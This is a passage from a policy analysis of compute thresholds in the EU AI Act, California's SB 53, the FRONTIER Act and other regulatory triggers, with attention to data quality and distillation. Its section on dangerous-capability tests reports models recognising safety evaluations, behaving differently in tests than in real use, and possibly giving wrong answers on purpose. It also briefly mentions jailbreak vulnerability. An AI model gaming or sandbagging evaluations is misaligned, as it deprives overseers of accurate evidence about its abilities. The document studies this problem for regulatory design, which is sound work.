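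Nobody outside the Commission has a reliable count of the models above that figure. Epoch AI identified 33 that probably exceeded it, plus 22 that it thought were below but couldn't rule out. Its list ends with releases from mid-2025, so the number is higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, puts the number at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

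France asked for an updated threshold in January 2025, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, according to Bertuzzi (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

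The Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators without new legislation, through a delegated act, which is a rule it adopts itself under a power in the law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, has been studying how to classify models. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the centre, examines how widely people use a model rather than how it was trained.

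### Who has the evidence to correct an error

Rebuttal and designation depend on different people, although they look symmetrical in the Act. A developer whose model is above the threshold knows what data it used, has the test results and saves money if the Commission agrees with it. The Commission only has to judge the argument. A developer whose model is below the threshold has the same knowledge but strong reasons not to share it, and the Commission has to find the model and make the case for designating it.

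The open-source exemption can make it harder for a regulator to get training documentation for models below 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can usually ask the developer of a general-purpose model for this documentation, but the developer of a free and open-source model may never have had to write it. Several of the strongest models below the threshold, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, have open weights, so the exemption could apply to them if their licences meet the Act's conditions.

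However, the AI Office can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. It can also start with public test scores, as Epoch AI did when it searched for models above the threshold. Where a developer hadn't disclosed enough to calculate compute, Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark results. In a check on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

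That result overstates the training compute of Qwen-2.5 72B and puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold. The error is useful for designation because it picks out a model that performed like one trained with about twice its compute, which a raw compute count would miss. A regulator that repeated the calculation every few months would get a short list of models to examine with little effort.

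Examining them properly takes staff, and the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If GovAI's forecast is right and the unit doesn't grow, there will be between three and nine models above the threshold for each staff member by the end of 2028, in addition to any below it that need examining. Older models will need less attention, and rebuttals will remove some. But a team that is busy with notifications will probably put off designations, because a developer that notifies the Commission expects an answer, while a model the team has missed has no notification to answer.

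### What a higher threshold would do

The case for raising the threshold is strong under the Act's own definition. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's later, much higher estimate for GPT-4.5 would add a third. Most of the others, such as the original GPT-4, are far less capable than the most advanced models of 2026. The only two from an EU company, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, would no longer be covered by any threshold above 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which helps explain France's interest in raising it.

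A higher threshold would also free staff for harder cases, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That projection counts only new training runs, so several models built on the same base count once.

The drawback is that a higher threshold would miss much more capable models. With a data multiplier of 3, a run of just over 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP can match a reference run at today's threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would leave the proportional gap unchanged, but with the same multiplier, a model trained with ten times as much compute could match a reference run at the new threshold while staying below it.

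For example, the earlier estimate puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's pretraining compute close to the current threshold, and its total might be above it once the Commission counts post-training and private synthetic data. Raising the threshold even modestly, to 3 × 10^25, could put this model, the leading open-weight model of late 2026, outside the presumption. The Commission would then have to designate it, and it is uncertain whether a model three months behind the leaders is "equivalent" to them.

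Raising the compute threshold alone therefore seems a bad tradeoff. It would reduce wrongful inclusions, which developers can already contest at their own expense, but increase the number of missed models, which only the AI Office can correct. If the Commission does raise the threshold, the same delegated act could add a benchmark score that creates the presumption regardless of compute. Developers whose models reached that score because of unusually good data would then have to notify the Commission, and the AI Office wouldn't have to discover those models first.

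## US reporting rules and bills: a higher line and who may move it

American lawmakers have mostly set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Neither California's law nor the main federal bill lets regulators designate a model below the threshold, as the European Commission can. If good data makes such a model unusually capable for its compute, the only way to cover it is to lower the threshold, and American laws and bills differ on who can do that.

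### The federal rule that lapsed

The figure of 10^26 comes from the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order allowed the Department of Commerce to raise or lower both this figure and the smaller one for biological data. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for collecting the reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final. According to Epoch AI, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, released in February 2025.

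In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). Digital Applied (2026) gives the review period as 30 days. Because the reviews are voluntary, a developer can skip them no matter how much compute it used.

### What California counts

States now impose the mandatory duties. In September 2025 California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would fall outside the law, however much compute its training used.

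SB 53's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This improves on counting pretraining alone, since developers now get much of their progress from post-training. But the law gives every operation the same weight, and it doesn't mention the compute used to filter or generate data or to train a teacher model.

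Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report when releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments too, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

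SB 53's release report has to cover details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to cover training compute or training data. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. That documentation could give the state some evidence about data quality, but it doesn't affect which models SB 53 covers.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Because the definition applies only to frontier models, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP can't pose a catastrophic risk under this law, however dangerous it is. The law encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

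The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave an early example of a risk the threshold missed. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking (taking over a model) and jailbreaking (getting around its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

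The higher threshold has the same problem as the EU's, but with different models. Llama 3.1-405B and the updated DeepSeek-V3 fall on opposite sides of 10^25, but both are well below 10^26. GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 by Epoch AI's central estimate, yet the updated DeepSeek-V3 scored almost exactly as well with about a thirtieth of the threshold compute.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take an approach similar to California's. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, outlines a shared framework in which developers publish their safety plans and report on their models and safety incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

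### Who can change California's figure

California twice considered letting officials adjust the scope of its rules. The first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. From 2027, a new state agency would have set the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have remained.

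That cost test would have limited the agency's ability to cover more models by lowering the compute figure. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run below 10^26 FLOP would have cost too little to be covered.

The second attempt, an earlier version of SB 53, would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the bill's scope to keep up with technology, according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted law puts the figure in the statute, so changing it takes another act of the legislature. The Carnegie Endowment notes that, from 2027, the California Department of Technology must write a yearly report to inform decisions about whether the thresholds need to change.

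In comments to the expert group advising the state, LawAI had argued for a way to update the figure. It expected a compute threshold to cover models it shouldn't, miss models it should cover, or both, and it named distillation and better algorithms among the reasons a model below the line might deserve attention. It also warned that lawmakers would probably leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody championed them. The yearly report is a partial answer because it could recommend a lower figure. The legislature would still have to act, though, and Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones.

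### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a frontier model in almost the same way as SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, larger companies above that threshold have more duties.

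| Tier | Company test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

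A discussion draft released in June had a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill has none in its lowest tier, so a company with no revenue would have basic duties as soon as it started training a model meant to pass 10^26.

A company has to cross the compute threshold to enter any of the tiers, so one that spent $20 billion on AI but kept each of its models below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under any tier. The threshold also limits the bill's strongest power, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary couldn't use it against a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on exceptionally good data, even if tests showed that the model posed the same risk.

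### A threshold that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to choose the levels that best separate the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk from the rest, considering factors such as advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the changing cost of training, and inflation. But the bill authorises the Under Secretary only to "increase" the thresholds.

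Some of these considerations support an increase. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar amounts, and cheaper hardware brings more developers over a fixed compute threshold. But as algorithms become more efficient, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same level of ability.

Suppose the first review comes two years after the bill is enacted. If efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year, the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start will take about 2.8 × 10^25. At the 2.7-fold rate implied by Mertens and colleagues' figures, it will take about 1.4 × 10^25. Even if the Under Secretary concluded that the threshold should be lowered to one of these figures, he or she could only keep it the same or raise it. After raising it too far, the Under Secretary could probably lower it again, but not below 10^26.

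Like SB 53, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model is one above the threshold. On a literal reading, no model below the threshold can present catastrophic risk, so an Under Secretary who asked whether the threshold was missing any such models would always have to answer no. A court might read the instruction more sensibly, but that still wouldn't give the Under Secretary the power to lower the threshold.

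There is a reasonable case for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Congress may not want an appointed official to extend audits and suspension powers to companies it never chose to regulate. Raising the threshold relieves developers of duties, so the risk of abuse is smaller and it is useful to be able to act quickly. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will be above 10^26 by the start of 2030, so an official who wants to cover only the leaders will probably have to raise the threshold.

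That argument would be stronger if the bill required the Under Secretary to follow the leading developers. But the bill's stated test is catastrophic risk, which doesn't fall just because other companies have moved further ahead. Better data therefore produces an error that the Under Secretary must look for but can't correct.

| Law or bill | Threshold (FLOP) | Who could change the compute figure without new legislation |
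|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Department of Commerce, up or down |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, with a cost above $100 million | A state agency from 2027, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, up only |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, up or down |

The FRONTIER Act could also keep states from setting a lower threshold, because it would bar them from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, independent audits or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. If the bill overrode SB 53, California's yearly report could still recommend a lower threshold, but the state would have no law to apply it to. A state that tried to impose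 the same duties on models above 10^25 would probably be barred too, unless a court decided that those models weren't frontier AI.

### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower federal threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The duties would apply to companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, and it recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also by Anthropic, repeats that the rules should apply only to companies that meet both the compute test and one of the financial tests.

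In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), from the technology site TechSpot.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the draft's compute threshold, which he gave as 10^25. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that compliance costs would weigh most on smaller developers and so help established companies, according to EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed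 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models.

Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP based on compute alone would no longer protect startups. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of that size would cost $7 million, and chips have become cheaper since. GovAI's forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 also supports his word "eventually", since many of those models will be far behind the leaders.

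The framework's company test addresses much of this objection. If the draft kept that test, a startup would have no duties until it reached $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Sacks's concern would then apply mainly to established companies that use AI heavily but don't lead the field. Whether the rules covered them would depend partly on whose computing operations count. For example, a software company with $600 million in AI revenue might fine-tune an open-weight model that had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The framework doesn't specify whether the original training would count towards the company's total. If it did, the rules could cover many firms that had never done a large training run.

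The hundredfold gap to the leading models is a weaker argument, because compute doesn't measure how far behind a model is. A threshold of 10^26 would almost certainly exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, while one of 10^25 might include it. Anthropic's company test would still apply at the lower threshold.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, mostly for reasons unrelated to compute. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would need a court order to block a model. He also calls it remarkably rigid, since the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. That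 criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, which only Congress could lower.

Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft leaves out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, and that it may be time to reconsider the risk thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, which the draft took from California. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers these concessions inadequate.

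### The student and the teacher under American rules

In the running example, the student model took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Some of its training text came from a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The EU's guidelines explain when the compute used to generate such text counts toward a model's training compute. Executive Order 14110 didn't mention that compute, and the definitions in SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework don't mention it either.

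SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list operations that the count includes, but don't say whether it includes generating training data. Because the lists needn't be complete, a regulator could argue that generating a private dataset for one model is part of training that model. The developer could reply that both texts refer to the computing power used to train a model, and that generating text isn't training. The developer's reading seems closer to the texts' ordinary meaning.

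The answer could determine whether this student crosses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as it does in the EU. It makes no difference at 10^26, because even the student's highest total under the EU's guidelines is only about a seventh of that. It does matter there for much larger runs. For example, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate data would cross the 10^26 threshold only if both counted.

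Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act mentions the teacher's training, but that training might count if the student began as a copy of the teacher. A developer can cut a large model down to a smaller one and then train it further, as Nvidia did with Minitron 4B. Both texts count the original training run when a developer modifies an earlier foundation model. If cutting the model down qualifies as a modification, the student's total would be about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, making it a frontier model. A student trained from scratch on the same teacher's output would stay at 2.7 × 10^24, even if the two performed equally well.

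The two texts may also differ when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases its weights, and another adds 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of further training. The combined 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP makes the result a frontier model under SB 53. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, and neither company meets that test. On a literal reading, the model would have no frontier developer, so nobody would have to report on it.

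The FRONTIER Act leaves out the words about the developer's own use of compute, so it might cover the second company. It might also cover a university group that lightly fine-tuned an open-weight model already above 10^26, because the lowest tier has no revenue test.

If one company makes both the teacher and the student, any further training of the teacher would push that model past 10^26 and make the company a frontier developer. The company's duties would cover the teacher but not a student trained from scratch. If a different company makes the student using paid access to the teacher, that company may have no duties under either text. Under Anthropic's framework, companies could report unauthorised distillation of their models to the government, so regulators might learn that such a student existed even though its compute left it outside the rules.

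## Other triggers for oversight

The American rules do not cover the distilled student because training compute is the only fact about a model that can bring it under them. Lawmakers could choose a different trigger, meaning the fact about a model or company that makes a legal duty apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, lists four kinds: properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model itself, such as test results, and its impact after release. The report recommends choosing a kind that fits the rule's purpose, then asking how early the trigger can be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify the result. LawAI suggested also asking how easily a developer could evade the trigger.

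Where data quality is the problem, five questions matter most in judging a trigger: whether people can know before training ends if it applies, whether it reflects gains from better data, whether an outsider can check it, whether a developer can game it, and what it costs small developers.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A law could apply to any model that does well on a test of a dangerous ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or troubleshooting work with viruses. This trigger would respond more directly to the data mix than any other. A biology test can distinguish two models that look identical by compute and general benchmarks, as it did with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models.

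If a model's score is to trigger oversight, someone has to set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose starting from an acceptable level of risk, working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and setting the threshold at the ability where the estimated risk becomes unacceptable. American aviation rules set such a level, allowing no more than one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight-hours. AI has no comparable accident record, so the threshold would depend heavily on judgement. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety and comparing what people can do with the model against a suitable base case.

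Tests for dangerous abilities give results only after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. The law could prescribe the tests and have someone other than the developer run them, but the regulator would still need a reason to test a particular model.

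Models have also become better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Neo Research found that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026). Their awareness of tests rose from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months (Chow, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, 2026).

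It isn't obvious how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts safety test results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

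Those experiments measured how models tend to behave, whereas tests of dangerous abilities measure what models can do. A model that recognises a virology exam could deliberately give wrong answers, but it still can't give correct ones beyond its ability. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one, and a law could treat a high score as conclusive and a low score as provisional. Such tests still miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects them as a primary trigger.

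Outsiders can run the tests if they have access to the model, and they need no permission if its weights are open. The cost to small developers depends on who supplies the tests. Building a benchmark such as WMDP is expensive, but others can reuse it. Developers also need to know the pass mark in advance. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", which developers cannot plan for.

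### A score on general benchmarks

A model's score on a broad capability index rises when better data makes the model more capable overall, and it also reflects gains from post-training. If a law used a threshold of 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index instead of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the status of five of the eight models compared earlier would change. The law would no longer cover Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4.5, but it would add Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

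The threshold would also fall within the error ranges of three of the eight models, including Grok 4, so their developers could reasonably dispute the result. An index changes as its makers add harder tests, so a law would have to specify a version or let an official recalibrate the threshold.

California nearly adopted such a trigger. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As LawAI explains, it also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks. Because this clause relied on expected performance, a developer could have applied it before training. But the comparison was a poor one, because no model from 2024 had used that much compute.

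A general capability score reveals little about any particular danger, so the law would treat two models with the same score alike, even if only one was trained on hazardous biology. That is tolerable if exceeding the threshold only leads to closer testing, but it would be harder to defend if the score alone decided which safeguards a model needed.

Developers normally tune models to raise their benchmark scores, which would bring more models under the law. A developer who wanted to avoid the law would have to accept low public scores, which customers use to compare models, or give the regulator a weaker version than it sells. The regulator can prevent the second by testing the released model, preferably with private questions. Small developers would face little extra work, since most already run standard benchmarks and few reach the top of the index.

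### A compute line that follows the leaders

A law could also use the moving threshold that Heim and Koessler describe, set at a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run took about 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be about 10^26. Developers could check before training whether they would cross it, provided the regulator published the figure regularly. The regulator would need the leading developers' compute totals, which companies increasingly keep secret, but it could require confidential reports.

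A threshold that moves with the most advanced models keeps the number of covered models manageable and spares most small developers. It also suits a law aimed at those models because it adjusts automatically. By contrast, a US agency can take from several months to several years to amend a fixed threshold, according to LawAI.

A threshold that rises with the largest training runs does not account for data quality, and it makes the problem worse over time. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and methods become 2.7 times as efficient, a model trained at next year's threshold will be as capable as one trained today with about 11 times the compute of the current threshold. The law soon stops covering new models of a given capability, however dangerous they are. The usual defence is that new dangers appear first in the leading models, but this is weaker for open-weight models that catch up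 later, because nobody can recall them.

If the threshold were set as a fraction of the largest training run's compute, one wasteful run could also raise it for every developer. GPT-4.5 took about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of one-tenth would have been about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 all later outscored GPT-4.5 using less than a sixth of that threshold. Basing the threshold on the median of several leading developers' largest runs would reduce this effect.

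Al Ramiah and colleagues, by contrast, propose a compute limit for halting dangerous training runs and suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The updated DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1-405B with about a twelfth of the compute. Lowering the EU threshold in proportion would have brought it to about 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This approach accounts for better data, but only after someone has built the first efficient model. The lower limit then applies to every developer, including those whose data has not improved.

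Either kind of moving threshold works only if operations are the right thing to count. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. LawAI recounts that the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

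### Tests of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending alone. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers use a spending test, but they apply only to companies that also cross its compute threshold.

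A company knows its budget long before a training run ends. A company-level trigger based on that budget doesn't need to measure data quality, because it covers everything the company builds. That would include a model like OpenAI's o1-mini, which was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. A company also can't avoid a test of total research spending by moving money from chips to curated data, as it could with a test of compute spending.

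Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example in which the data mix matters. A company has a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone, and a rule applied to one model at a time could miss it. Their approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, whichever model they appeared in.

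An auditor could check the spending using company accounts, although a diversified firm would have some freedom to decide what counts as AI research. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already handle this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. They add that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

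The more serious weakness of company-based triggers is that they can miss a small company with a strong model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models, and it advises against generic company tests. Part of its criticism is that measures such as the number of employees would miss some leading laboratories and include large firms that are only trying out AI. A test based on AI spending avoids most of that problem, but it would still miss a small firm that distils a strong model.

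At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student in the running example costs about $1.9 million to train. Adding a million checked programming solutions, at the 52 cents each reported for *SERA*'s example, brings the total to about $2.4 million. Even if staff and failed experiments added ten times that amount, the firm's spending would be far below $1 billion. According to Caputo (2025), the case for concentrating on large companies depends on pretraining, because regulators could identify the few firms that had the resources for it. That case weakens as developers find other ways to improve their models.

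Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, but argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A law that regulates companies could indirectly address distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's output, by requiring the teacher's owner to look for customers who extract its output in bulk. This wouldn't work if the teacher has open weights, because people can run it themselves without becoming customers.

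### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar threshold for AI would cover models whose failure could disrupt many people at once. The AI Act already lists reach among its criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk.

The number of users is unknown until after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that by then it is too late to require care in choosing the training data. Better data affects the number of users only indirectly, by making a model more attractive. The operator of a closed service can report how many users it has, and an auditor can check the figure, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. The report suggests collecting download figures from the sites that host models, though one download could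 serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers.

The number of users is the wrong measure of catastrophic misuse risk, because one person with a capable model may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a company could use a dangerous model only internally. LawAI considers deployment a useful guide to the kind of risk, since some harms grow with the number of users, but usually not sufficient alone. A threshold based on user numbers would not burden small developers until their products became popular, but a start-up with a harmless chatbot could then face the same duties as a leading laboratory.

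### Data as a trigger

If data can make a small model dangerous, a law might base oversight on the data itself. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that risk comes from the combination of a model and the data it encounters in training and use. In their extreme example, a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about designing chemical weapons.

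One proposal is to standardize documentation for datasets, including records of where each part came from. Applying a shared list of risky kinds of information, ranked by severity, to those records could then give a first estimate of what a model might be able to do. The proposal would also use laws on personal data, classified material and child sexual abuse images, which already restrict some of what developers can put in a training set. All of this could happen before training begins.

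A trigger based on the content of training data is easier to write than one based on its quality. A crude example was Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily" biological sequence data. The word "primarily" looks especially unsuitable given a finding, cited by Gupta and colleagues, that models are more likely to memorise unusual items than typical ones. A small share of hazardous text can therefore matter in a very large dataset.

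Screening the content can't catch everything, because a model may combine harmless facts into a dangerous result. Gupta and colleagues call this derivation and concede that it is hard to measure. People can also supply the missing text when they use the model. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that oversight should extend to the data a model receives after release, but developers of open-weight models can't control that data.

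Developers must already disclose some information about their training data under the EU AI Act, which requires public summaries, and AB 2013, California's 2024 law on training-data documentation. Neither law imposes stricter duties based on what developers disclose, although the European Commission could use a summary as evidence when designating a model.

A training data summary would rarely let anyone estimate data quality. An accurate summary could describe FLUX and DCLM, the two pipelines compared earlier, in nearly the same words, even though FLUX needed about a third less compute. The share of synthetic text doesn't reliably indicate quality either, because the value of that text depends on how a model produced it. A summary is more useful for showing what the data contains, such as viral sequences or the output of another company's model, if the developer has to disclose it.

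Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because they can't see the data. Before these laws took effect, disclosure was poor. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 major developers an average score of 32 per cent for openness about data sources. Detailed records also take work to keep, and a small developer that relies on other people's datasets may not have the information.

A regulator that wanted to measure quality would learn much more from a sample of the data. It could repeat the FLUX experiment by training two 3-billion-parameter models, one on 60 billion tokens from the developer and the other on 60 billion from a public reference dataset. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the two runs would cost less than $2,000 in chip time. In the running example, the sample would be about 3 per cent of the curated run's dataset.

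A regulator could estimate the compute multiplier before the main run ended by training small test models on a sample of the developer's data. The estimate would only be for a small model, and it wouldn't cover the data used in post-training. The regulator would also need to draw the sample at random, since a developer could skew the result by choosing it. The main obstacle is access to the data rather than the price of the experiment. Companies would object to handing over valuable data, though the regulator could train the test models inside the developer's own facilities.

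### The two examples under each trigger

The curated run used 4 × 10^24 FLOP but matches a reference run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The distilled student used 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In the table, the benchmark line is assumed to be the score a reference run reaches with 10^25 FLOP, and the relative line is assumed to be a tenth of 10^27 FLOP.

| Trigger | Does it cover the curated run? | Does it cover the distilled student? | When is the answer known? |
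|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line of 10^25 FLOP, counting only the model's own training | No | No | Before training |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Only if its data taught those abilities | Only if it learned them from the teacher or its other data | After training |
| General benchmark score | Yes | Probably, if the teacher helped enough | After training, with a forecast earlier |
| Compute relative to the leaders | No | No | Before training, once the line is public |
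| Company spending of $1 billion | Only if a large company built it | Only if a large company built it | Before training |
| 45 million users | Only if it becomes popular | Only if it becomes popular | After release |
| Training data | Only if the regulator measures quality from a sample | Yes, if the rule covers output from strong models | Before training |
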